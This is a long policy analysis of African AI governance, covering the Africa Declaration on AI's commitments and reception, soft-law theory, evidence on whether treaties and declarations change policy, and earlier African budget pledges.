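These complaints could apply to any country. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, makes the African case by separating model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether the people affected can challenge it. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of borrowing, or a medical translation tool may fail in a language nobody tested. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country where courts and data-protection authorities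 are weak.

The summits favour transparency by developers and voluntary commitments, which work best where regulators, courts and the press can act on what companies disclose. Where those institutions are weak, a company can publish its test results and face no consequences. Orembo reports that at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

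Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, list harms that they say Africans have already suffered. They report that AI-altered audio spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC report on misinformation about academic qualifications, so AI's part in it is uncertain. Their Ghanaian case is better documented. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to generate comments about the presidential election. They also describe activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda and surveillance cameras in Zimbabwe.

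The objection applies more to the Bletchley agenda than to the declaration as a whole. The governments there acknowledged risks in housing, employment and justice, and called bias and privacy "critically important", but both items on their agenda for action concerned frontier AI. The later summits did not really address the objection either. They shifted the focus from frontier risk to access to AI, and the deployment harms Orembo raises got little attention in Paris and even less in New Delhi. A government seeking help with unfair credit scoring could quote more from the Bletchley preamble than from the entire New Delhi text.

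Other African researchers reply that frontier risks are Africa's problem too. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examines the role of Global South countries in governing AI that might cause global damage. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The basic argument is that an engineered pathogen or an automated cyberattack would not stop at the borders of the country where the model was built, and an African government cannot prevent either through domestic regulation because the companies building the models are elsewhere.

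*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same failure could do more damage in Africa. It treats risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability. A model's capabilities may be the same everywhere, but fragile and interdependent infrastructure is less able to absorb a shock, and testers in rich countries may never examine how a failure would spread through it.

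Ireri and colleagues' definition of severe harm shows how a threshold can leave small economies out. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI set the financial threshold for the gravest harms at hundreds of billions of dollars. Rwanda's economy produces roughly $14 billion a year, so AI could destroy a whole year's output without reaching that threshold, unless the event also killed or injured thousands of people. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP, which for Rwanda would be about $700 million. An African government could have raised this kind of point when the Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk. The paper offers a way to find such risks but does not estimate how likely they are.

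The case that African states are exposed is therefore fairly strong, though it rests more on reasoning than on past disasters. There is less support for the claim that signing gives them a say. At Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss testing frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Singapore and South Korea among the participants but no African state, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the main declaration the day before. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found a "glaring absence" of leadership from outside the rich world in the summits that Britain, South Korea and France hosted.

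The two sides of this dispute agree on more than their titles suggest. Orembo calls concerns about frontier models legitimate, and Segun and colleagues accept that the risks are universal, though unequally spread. Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock co-wrote both the Segun and the Ireri papers. Both sides want AI systems tested in African languages and conditions, which would help reveal failed medical translations as well as dangers to the power grid. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, a separate set of pledges from the 2026 summit, are meant to expand this kind of evidence across the Global South. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* supports that aim and calls for stronger implementation.

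## What the Africa Declaration on AI promises

African organisations ran the drafting of the Africa Declaration, so it is a better guide to what African governments want from AI than any of the summit statements. They mainly want to build things, and in AI Expo Africa's copy the signatories promise regional data centres, a continental high-speed network, new university programmes and a $60 billion fund. The promises are brief. Deneys put the text at five pages, including the French version.

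### Drafters and sources

Qhala, Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution facilitated the text with support from the Gates Foundation, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. All three had a stake in the subject. Qhala had already contributed to Kenya's and Nigeria's national AI strategies and convened roundtables with more than 30 African ICT ministers, according to The Star. Smart Africa's Steering Committee was to lead the advisory council that the signatories endorsed. The Rwandan centre was to host a hub for expanding AI projects in health, farming and education, which Rwanda and the Gates Foundation agreed to launch at the same summit. It is hard to see who else would have done the work, but these interests may help explain why the declaration covers hubs, infrastructure and councils in more detail than regulation.

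The African Union had a smaller role in the declaration than in its own *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). The AU Commission led the preparation of that strategy, and ICT ministers endorsed it unanimously in June 2024, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The Commission's chairperson and its infrastructure commissioner attended in Kigali, but Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, noticed few other AU staff. More than 20 African leaders, including ICT ministers, were at the launch, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation*. Many of the 52 listed states therefore probably had no minister there.

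Most of the Declaration's content comes from the AU strategy. Four of the strategy's five focus areas have clear counterparts among the Declaration's commitments. The fifth, reducing risks, has no separate group of commitments, though parts of it appear in the guiding principles and in the clauses on data and governance. The Declaration also leaves out the strategy's timetable.

The Declaration takes much less from the earlier summits. Its preamble refers to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris without specifying any. It is closest to the Paris statement, which aims to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's copy. The Paris signatories had expected follow-up on their commitments, but the Declaration provides none. It also does not mention the public-interest AI platform that three African governments had helped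 to found.

### The seven groups of commitments

The table shows how much of each promise an outsider could check.

| Group | Responsible body | Quantity | Deadline | Source of money | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | No | No | No | Partly, through the fund | No |
| Data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compute | No | No | No | Partly, through the fund | No |
| Market | No | No | No | Partly, through the fund and unnamed investors | No |
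| Investment | No | $60 billion | No | Types of capital, but no contributors | No |
| Governance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Institutional cooperation | Smart Africa's Steering Committee, for the council | No | No | No | No |

On talent, the signatories promise AI education for young people at all levels, university curricula that teach globally competitive skills, stronger PhD programmes and public training in AI literacy. They also endorse an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora, which is meant to promote research and inform policymakers. The declaration does not make the panel, or anyone else, responsible for the education programmes.

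The data commitments begin with a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, covering healthcare, farming, education and climate resilience. The signatories also promise common formats, encryption standards and protection for consumers and intellectual property. Of all the groups of commitments, these have the clearest standards to follow, because the declaration ties them to the AU Data Policy Framework and national data-protection laws. But they have no budget, and the fund's list of purposes omits data.

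The commitments on compute are probably the most expensive. The signatories "shall ensure" computing infrastructure for all regions of the continent and affordable high-performance computing for universities, research centres and start-ups. They also promise to connect regional data centres through a continental network. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The declaration sets no target for processors, sites or prices, so one modest data centre in each region might satisfy the wording. Okolo warned that a continental push on AI could favour larger economies and marginalise smaller ones, and this clause would not prevent that because it covers all regions rather than all countries.

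The market commitments cover regional hubs for AI companies, places to try out products under relaxed rules, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The procurement promise is unusual because a government could carry it out alone by changing its purchasing rules. But the declaration does not define an African product, so it is unclear whether a diagnostic tool would count if a Kenyan hospital bought it from a Nairobi company that had adapted an American model. Lacina Koné, Smart Africa's chief executive, said in June 2025 that more than 1,000 African start-ups were building on American and Chinese models located outside the continent, according to *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

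The Declaration's only number is in its investment clause, which states that a "$60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. The clause does not specify who will establish the fund. No government, company or foundation offers a share, and the fund has no opening date. The Declaration also does not specify how the money would be divided. An equal split, which nobody proposed, would give each signatory state about $1.15 billion, or roughly 8% of a year's output in Rwanda.

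Some accounts made the fund sound more certain than it was. The blog post *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) reported that states had "pledged $60 billion", and CIL (2025), a newsletter from a law centre at the National University of Singapore, listed creating the fund among the key commitments. According to The New Times, Crystal Rugege of the Rwandan centre spoke more carefully of "ambitions to raise" the money.

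The separate agreement on the Rwandan hub was a firmer promise because it had a donor, a set period and a responsible ministry. It was for $7.5 million over three years, with Rwanda's ICT ministry in the lead, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025). That is one eight-thousandth of the proposed fund. By the hub's launch in October 2025, the Gates Foundation's funding exceeded $15 million, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*.

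The governance commitments are softly worded. The governments "shall support adopting" national AI policies in line with the AU strategy, which is not quite a promise to adopt one. A government without an AI policy could meet this commitment by encouraging other countries to adopt theirs. The governments also support a continent-wide platform for sharing knowledge about regulation, and will promote cooperation on moving data across borders.

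The last group, institutional cooperation, endorses an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's Steering Committee, which the AU Commission and the UN's telecommunication agency co-chair. This is the only clause that assigns a task to an existing body. PC Tech Magazine described the endorsement as "in principle", with an operational roadmap to follow later in 2025. The council is to provide strategic direction and expertise, but the signatories did not ask it to monitor whether they kept their other promises.

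### "We shall" and "we resolve"

The Africa Declaration is worded more firmly than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments "resolved" to cooperate and repeatedly qualified their promises with "as appropriate". It uses "we shall" ten times and never uses "as appropriate".

"Shall" is the usual verb for an obligation in a treaty, and the Declaration's closing formula about duly authorised officials is also treaty language. The text has no clause saying that it is non-binding, so under the approach that the International Law Commission's drafting committee has proposed, a reader would have to weigh the other evidence. That evidence strongly suggests that the Declaration is not a treaty. It has no provisions for ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, and its organisers announced it as the outcome of a two-day summit. "We shall" therefore creates no legal duty, and neither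 does "we resolve".

The declaration's use of "we" also weakens its promises. Most of the commitments belong to all the signatories together, so it would be hard to show that any one country had broken them. If Africa still has no continental high-speed network in 2035, for example, Lesotho could not fairly be blamed for failing to build one alone. The Bletchley Declaration's clause on "respective" policies was vague, but it at least applied to each country separately.

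The Declaration also does not require anyone to report back. Rugege, the organiser, came closest to setting a test when she asked participants in her closing remarks to make sure that "next time we meet, we are reporting on progress", with infrastructure built and companies scaled up, but that request is not in the text.

### How far it treats AI safety

The Declaration mentions risks three times: in the preamble, in the promise to teach citizens about AI, and in the scientific panel's remit. It never uses the words "safety" or "frontier". The signatories want a "safe" African AI economy, but they do not explain what would make it safe.

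The main clause on protection is a guiding principle, "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm", which also covers privacy, transparency, human dignity and rights. It does not specify who must implement the safeguards or which harms they should prevent. The commitments on data security and consumer protection make it somewhat more concrete, but they deal with how organisations handle information rather than what an AI model can do.

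The scientific panel's remit includes research on AI's risks, opportunities, and social and economic impact, so it could study more serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. But the panel's job is to "advocate for" research and supply policymakers with knowledge. The signatories gave it no laboratory, no access to companies' models and no authority to test them.

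The Declaration has no equivalent of Bletchley's two main items on frontier AI, which are a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and policies based on those risks. It also lacks Bletchley's expectation that developers of frontier AI take particular responsibility for testing their systems. This last omission is the hardest to explain by a shortage of resources, because a sentence about companies' responsibilities would have cost African governments nothing. The organisers also had access to such companies, since C4IR Rwanda's programme for the summit included remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and listed the Google executive James Manyika as a speaker. The organisers have not given a reason for the omission, but they may have wanted to attract investment from these companies rather than lecture them.

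The Declaration fits a wider pattern. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) rated how much weight AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the AU gave to development and safety. All rated high on development, but six of the thirteen countries rated low on safety. Where governments did discuss risks, they concentrated on near-term ones such as disinformation, biased algorithms and privacy. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that these are easier to act on because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements of what official documents emphasise, and do not measure what governments do.

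The Declaration's priorities can be defended even on safety grounds. Segun and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex tests on frontier models. If the signatories delivered the affordable computing they promised to universities, they would remove one obstacle to that work, though it would still need people and money. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues cite, only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Their paper, which has a co-author from Qhala, proposes an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages, neither of which is in the Declaration.

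### Reception

Supporters mostly valued the Declaration as a common African position. CADE called it a "unified vision". Okolo described it as the continent's first cohesive agreement on AI, although she counted 49 signatory states rather than the 52 on the published list. Shikoh Gitau, Qhala's chief executive, argued that it was timely because Africa's AI sector was "fragmented and underfunded". Her argument has some force, because few African countries could afford large computing facilities alone, and an agreed list of priorities gives governments and donors a starting point. IT-Online reported that a later forum of African ministers in Cape Town built on the Declaration by calling for shared computing power and local-language models.

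In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), Stephanie Ifayemi, a policy director at the international non-profit, saw "a shared commitment to specific objectives" in the Declaration. She thought the scientific panel and a possible African AI safety institute could become cornerstones of AI governance on the continent. The institute came up in a panel discussion at the summit but is not in the Declaration. She also wanted civil society, workers and citizens to have a central part in what followed.

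In CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start*, Steve Mbego praised the choice of subjects and the references to human dignity, but found the text "very, very fluffy in parts". He asked who would write and fund the continent-wide curricula, what would keep graduates from emigrating, and how a high-speed computing network would run where electricity is unreliable. His main complaint was that the signatories had not ranked their priorities, so a reader could not tell whether the council or processors for research laboratories should come first. He proposed choosing three to five universities and funding them properly.

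The wording supports most of this. The Declaration sets no budgets, which a defender could excuse by saying that a declaration sets a direction and leaves the details to a later plan. But the signatories did not commission a plan or set a date for one. Okolo said the Declaration's success depended on whether governments followed through, and noted that earlier AI declarations had been opaque about how they would be carried out and what became of their funding commitments. Organisers of a workshop at the African Internet Governance Forum, AfIGF (2025), tried to fill part of the gap by offering strategies for implementing the Declaration nationally and locally.

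Other critics were more concerned with who had been left out. Groups including Mozilla and the Ugandan organisation Pollicy helped write CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025), a joint call to the summit's organisers, co-chairs and African leaders. The groups welcomed the summit's discussions but asked for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in governance, and money for inclusive AI development. Their demands concerned the summit as a whole rather than particular clauses of the Declaration.

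The summit's theme was economic opportunity for Africa's workforce, yet the Africa Declaration on AI mentions neither workers nor wages. It refers to people mainly as future AI practitioners to train or as citizens to inform. It mentions civil society once, as a source of experts for the council.

Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* finds the same gap in the AU strategy that the Declaration follows. Kenyan data labellers, who prepare the material that companies use to train AI, earn $1.32 to $2 an hour and have petitioned parliament over their conditions. The article argues that a framework organised around "development" can count such work as job creation without any check on whether it is exploitative. It recommends specific rules, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced and domestic workers, and independent safety audits for content moderators. Mbego, who has urged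 governments to secure computing power before writing governance frameworks, would probably not put these rules first, but also wants promises that can be tested.

The organisers do not appear to have answered these criticisms of the text directly. They came closest at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, where Koné and Gitau joined a discussion with Neema Iyer, Pollicy's founder. Iyer asked who was missing when governments met to discuss AI, and mentioned women's rights organisations, trade unions, journalists and researchers. She also asked how anyone would put "all these beautiful policies and frameworks" into practice.

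At the start of the session, before Iyer raised her questions, the moderator asked how AI could strengthen democratic governance. Koné said the Africa AI Council would work on computing power, data, algorithms, governance and markets. He said its funding "should be and will be blended", with mobile operators and other companies contributing because they needed AI to survive. Gitau, who spoke after Iyer, also asked how to get from "paper to pavement" and described efforts to involve young Africans in drafting policy. She said democratising AI meant giving everyone access to the same opportunities and resources. Neither took up the question of trade unions.

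## How a pledge without legal force can change policy, or only signal alignment

Shikoh Gitau's question about how to get from "paper to pavement" is an old one in the study of international agreements. Scholars call non-binding texts like the AI declarations soft law. A declaration can change policy in several ways, but a government can also sign one to advertise a policy it already has, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

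### Why governments choose soft law

Governments routinely negotiate agreements and then declare that no court can enforce them, which companies rarely do. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) tried to explain why. Sometimes governments only need to settle on a common standard, such as a data format, and each then has its own reasons to follow it. In other cases they worry about what happens after a breach. Breaking a treaty harms a government's reputation more than breaking a declaration does, and it provokes more retaliation. This deters breaches, but the lost reputation does not compensate the injured side as damages would in a contract case, so both sides can end up worse off. Governments that expect some promises to be broken may therefore prefer non-binding ones.

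Governments also choose non-binding texts because they don't know whether today's rules will still make sense in a few years. A government can depart from a non-binding text more easily, and perhaps persuade others to follow. Guzman and Meyer also count as soft law the non-binding interpretations that tribunals and international organisations give of binding rules, but no tribunal oversees the AI declarations.

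Soft law is a reasonable choice for AI, which changes quickly, and for governments that cannot be sure they will have the money or electricity to do what they promise. But governments have less incentive to keep a promise they can break with few consequences. Guzman and Meyer call this incentive "compliance pull".

Political scientists often rate agreements by how far they legally bind participants (obligation), how exactly they define what participants must do (precision), and how much authority they give a third party to interpret the rules and settle disputes (delegation). The Africa Declaration is low on obligation and precision and almost at zero on delegation, since its council can only advise. The Malabo Convention is much higher on obligation.

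None of these scales measures how much a government has to change. A non-binding text can be very demanding, as when African governments pledged fixed shares of their budgets to health and farming, while a binding treaty may require only what its members already do. Negotiators often accept ambitious aims because the text is not binding, or weaken the aims to get a treaty.

### Five routes from a signature to a policy

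*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, an evaluation of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, distinguishes whether the recommended policies work from whether the treaty led governments to adopt them. It lists several ways a treaty could lead governments to adopt policies, including agenda-setting, public awareness, and financial and social pressure. For the AI declarations, five ways of influencing policy seem plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

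The simplest way a pledge can change policy is by being copied. An official brings the text home, a ministry with few AI specialists borrows its headings and phrases for a national strategy, and the cabinet adopts the result. The evidence would be drafts, dated after the summit, that cite the declaration or share unusual wording with it. Similar themes would not be enough, because the Africa Declaration borrows so much from the AU strategy that a ministry that copied the strategy would produce much the same document. The declaration may also have taken ideas from national strategies, through Qhala's earlier work on Kenya's and Nigeria's.

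Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians can also quote a promise back to the government that made it. For this to change policy, they have to know about the declaration, raise it in a petition, lawsuit or budget hearing, and have enough support that ministers would rather act than explain why they haven't. This would leave a public record of parliamentary questions, court filings and ministers' replies that mention the text. The declaration also has to cover the subject. A university demanding affordable computing power could quote the Africa Declaration, but Kenyan data labellers could not quote it on pay, because it does not cover wages. A treaty is more useful in court. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the tobacco treaty was extremely important when Uruguay defended a public-health measure before a tribunal.

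Reputational pressure comes from other governments. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States signed in 1979 but declined to ratify. The United States and the Soviet Union still kept to its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did. They had strong reasons to watch each other's missiles, whereas African governments have less reason to watch each other's AI policies. The Africa Declaration's promises are also collective, which makes it hard to single out a government that has done nothing. If peer pressure were working, officials would hurry to finish a strategy before a follow-up summit, and delegates would ask governments that had fallen behind to explain why.

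A signature may also bring in money or expertise. A donor might offer a government consultants, training or computing power because it signed, and the ministry might use them to write a strategy it could not have written alone. Grant agreements that cite the declaration would be good evidence of this, and eligibility rules that exclude non-signatories would be better. A grant that arrived after the summit would prove little, since donors like to work with governments that are already active. It would help to know whether donors made the same offer to similar governments that did not sign.

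The slowest way a pledge can change policy is by leading to binding rules. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding text in 1948, but did not adopt the two treaties that turned most of its contents into legal duties until 1966. Governments can also start with a general treaty and add to it, as they did on tobacco with a protocol on illicit trade that was adopted in 2012 and came into force in 2018. A mandate to negotiate, followed by drafts that reuse a declaration's wording, would be evidence that the declaration was leading to binding rules. None of the AI declarations opens treaty negotiations, but a national parliament could still write one of the promises into law by itself.

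### High compliance and easy promises

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that even near-universal compliance with an agreement might be weak evidence of the agreement's power. The paper was a response to scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties, with little need for enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attributed this compliance to the fact that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

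They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about the same small number of mistakes in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what they agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

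Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how much states must change their behaviour to comply, compared with how they would have acted if there were no treaty. They modelled two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs if they did not cooperate. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs the threat of a longer punishment to sustain it. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

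The Bletchley Declaration requires so little of Kenya that the country could hardly have broken it. The Africa Declaration requires more if its signatories meant to provide computing infrastructure for every region, but it sets no deadline, so they can postpone the spending indefinitely.

The tariff model fits the African promises less well than the orchestra story does, because a country that secretly keeps its tariffs high gains at its partner's expense, while one that fails to build a data centre saves some money without exploiting anyone. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues were criticising blamed most breaches on ambiguous texts, limited state capacity, and social or economic changes outside a government's control. They recommended technical and financial help, more transparency and better ways to settle disputes. Those remedies make sense for a ministry that wants an AI strategy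 and has nobody to write it, but they would do little for one that signed with no intention of acting.

### Signatories that would have acted anyway

A selection effect can make a declaration appear to change policy when it does not. Suppose 10 of 20 governments are already drafting an AI strategy when a declaration opens for signature. Eight of those 10 sign, as do two of the other 10. Even if signing has no effect, and every government that was drafting a strategy finishes it while none of the others starts, eight of the 10 signatories will have a strategy, compared with two of the 10 non-signatories.

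| | Already drafting | Not drafting | Total | Share that end up with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Did not sign | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |

Signatories are 60 percentage points more likely than non-signatories to end up with a strategy, though the declaration caused none of these strategies. Comparing governments before and after the summit does little to reveal this. None of the 20 had a finished strategy beforehand, so both groups start at zero and the comparison shows the same 60-point gap.

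The solution in this example is to compare signatories with non-signatories separately among governments that were already drafting and those that were not. Every government in the first group finishes and none in the second does, whether or not they signed, so the gap between signatories and non-signatories disappears within each group. But this requires knowing which governments were already drafting, and the evidence for that may be an unpublished consultant's contract or a minister's private enthusiasm.

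Suppose instead that signing prompts the two signatories that were not already drafting strategies to write them. All 10 signatories now have a strategy, compared with two of the 10 non-signatories, and the gap grows to 80 points. The declaration has raised the signatories' rate from 80% to 100%, so its effect on them is 20 points, a quarter of the gap. The evidence of that effect comes from the two governments that had no plans for a strategy when they signed.

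Rwanda adopted its AI policy before the Bletchley summit and Nigeria had already announced a strategy, so a simple comparison of signatories' and non-signatories' policies after Bletchley would be skewed because governments already interested in AI policy chose to sign. Such self-selection is unlikely with the Africa Declaration, since 52 of the AU's 55 members are on its list, but that leaves only three states for comparison.

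### The dispute over IMF commitments

The best-known argument about selection in treaty research concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward them for accepting or punish them for staying out. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for measurable differences between countries. She argued that signing made it more damaging to a government's reputation to go back on its word later.

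von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of their yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came before signing. Starting about four years before they signed, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged this pattern, because it usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions first and to sign afterwards.

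Von Stein's method tried to account for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a leader's commitment to open markets. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

propensity to sign = measured factors + *u*

propensity to restrict = measured factors + *e*

Here *u* and *e* stand for everything unmeasured. The full model estimates the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, an ordinary comparison that controls for the measured factors will correctly estimate the treaty's effect. If they are negatively correlated, the unmeasured factors that make a government more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, and an ordinary comparison wrongly attributes their effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for signatories, on a scale from −1 to 1. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which was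 not statistically distinguishable from zero.

After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect estimated with the ordinary method, depending on how long ago the country had last imposed restrictions. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, showing markets which governments were already able and willing to comply.

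Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and then try harder in a crisis because it signed. It may also change its policy in advance because it knows a commitment is coming, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. They also found that removing the correction for hidden causes from von Stein's model raised the estimated effect in the second year only from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap with the original 27 therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled time.

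Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, using their past restrictions, openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and other measures. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43. Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference between the pairs. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, used a method that allows for hidden causes but makes less rigid assumptions than von Stein's. They found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted much longer.

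The effect of that binding commitment is therefore real but disputed, even with three decades of yearly data. The AI declarations are much newer, and many of their promises have no yes-or-no test like the one for payment restrictions, so statistics are unlikely to settle what they have changed. Drafting records, budgets and the order of events in each country will probably be more useful.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

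A 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman looked at treaties in general. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale to compare, for example, a change in pollution with a change in child labour. They pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

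In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also seemed to do less, perhaps because each additional government had something it wanted to weaken, but the evidence was only suggestive.

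Some treaties appeared to do harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for "diplomatic rewards", knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. Such a result could also arise without any harm from the treaty, if the states that join already differ from those that don't. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argued that this selection effect probably explains why states that join human rights treaties appear to commit more abuses.

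Even if most binding treaties fail, the review does not quite show that non-binding declarations do worse. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), which set out the plan for the review, included "declarations" in a list of names for international law, but the published conclusions are about treaties. The outcomes also varied widely, from new regulations to people's health. Publishing an AI strategy is much easier than reducing child labour, so a declaration might lead a government to publish a strategy even if treaties often fail to reduce child labour.

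The review's findings on timing are more encouraging for declarations. Studies that measured effects from the moment of signing found larger ones than studies that measured from ratification, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that treaties work mainly through the contacts and shared expectations that build up during negotiation. Governments negotiate and join declarations too, so declarations could bring some of the same benefit. But governments that had already changed course, as in von Stein's data, would produce a similar pattern because they would look best around the time they signed.

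More direct evidence comes from the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* covers four high-income countries, where researchers questioned officials and other informed people eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. These countries benefit from recruiting foreign nurses and doctors, so they had a reason to keep their policies unchanged. African governments mostly want the AI skills and computing power they have promised, so the code is a harder test of voluntary promises than the Africa Declaration would be.

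### What a government gains by signalling

Signing a pledge can benefit a government even if its policies stay the same. A commitment is informative to investors when it is hard to make. In von Stein's account, accepting Article VIII was informative to markets because governments first had to remove their restrictions, which was hard enough to deter those that were not serious. Joining an AI declaration takes only an email from a ministry. The Africa Declaration does not help an investor choose between Ghana and Zambia, because both support it. Electricity prices, data laws and the budget would be more useful.

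A signature may be more useful to donors, because they often need a government partner and a document that justifies the grant. A ministry that has endorsed shared datasets and AI training can cite the declaration when it applies for money for either. Citing it requires almost nothing of the ministry, and the donor can still ask for a budget or a named official before paying.

For many governments, diplomatic standing is probably the main reward. Signing shows that a country takes part in discussions about an important technology, and its absence can be awkward to explain when its neighbours have signed. A government's choice of text can also signal alignment without requiring it to change a law. Governments that joined the Paris statement backed a text that the United States and the United Kingdom had rejected, while those that joined the New Delhi text a year later did so alongside the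 United States, China and Russia.

The standing a government gains by signing can also lead to invitations to later summits. For Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, Bletchley led to an invitation to Seoul, though Kenya's later role as a working-group co-chair for New Delhi may owe as much to its technology sector and diplomats as to its earlier signatures. Officials who attend these meetings can return with contacts, technical advice or an offer of training, which might help even a signature made mainly for show to produce a policy. But officials can also keep attending summits while their ministry has no budget for AI.

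## What happened to earlier African pledges that were measured

The AI declarations are too recent to know their long-run effects, but African leaders have made non-binding pledges for decades, some with numerical targets. They promised a share of public budgets to health in 2001 and a share to agriculture in 2003. In 2014 they added a regular scorecard for agriculture, and in 2023 they set a target for renewable energy. A government can make substantial progress towards a target and still miss it, or make progress for reasons unrelated to the pledge, so the table separates whether the target was met, how much progress was made, and whether the pledge contributed.

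| Pledge | Was the target met? | Did behaviour move towards it? | Evidence that the declaration helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuja, 2001: 15% of budgets for health | By 5 of 52 governments in at least one year, and by one in 2023 | Hardly | Almost none |
| Maputo, 2003: 10% of budgets for agriculture | By about five governments in an average year | No, the average share kept falling | Conflicting |
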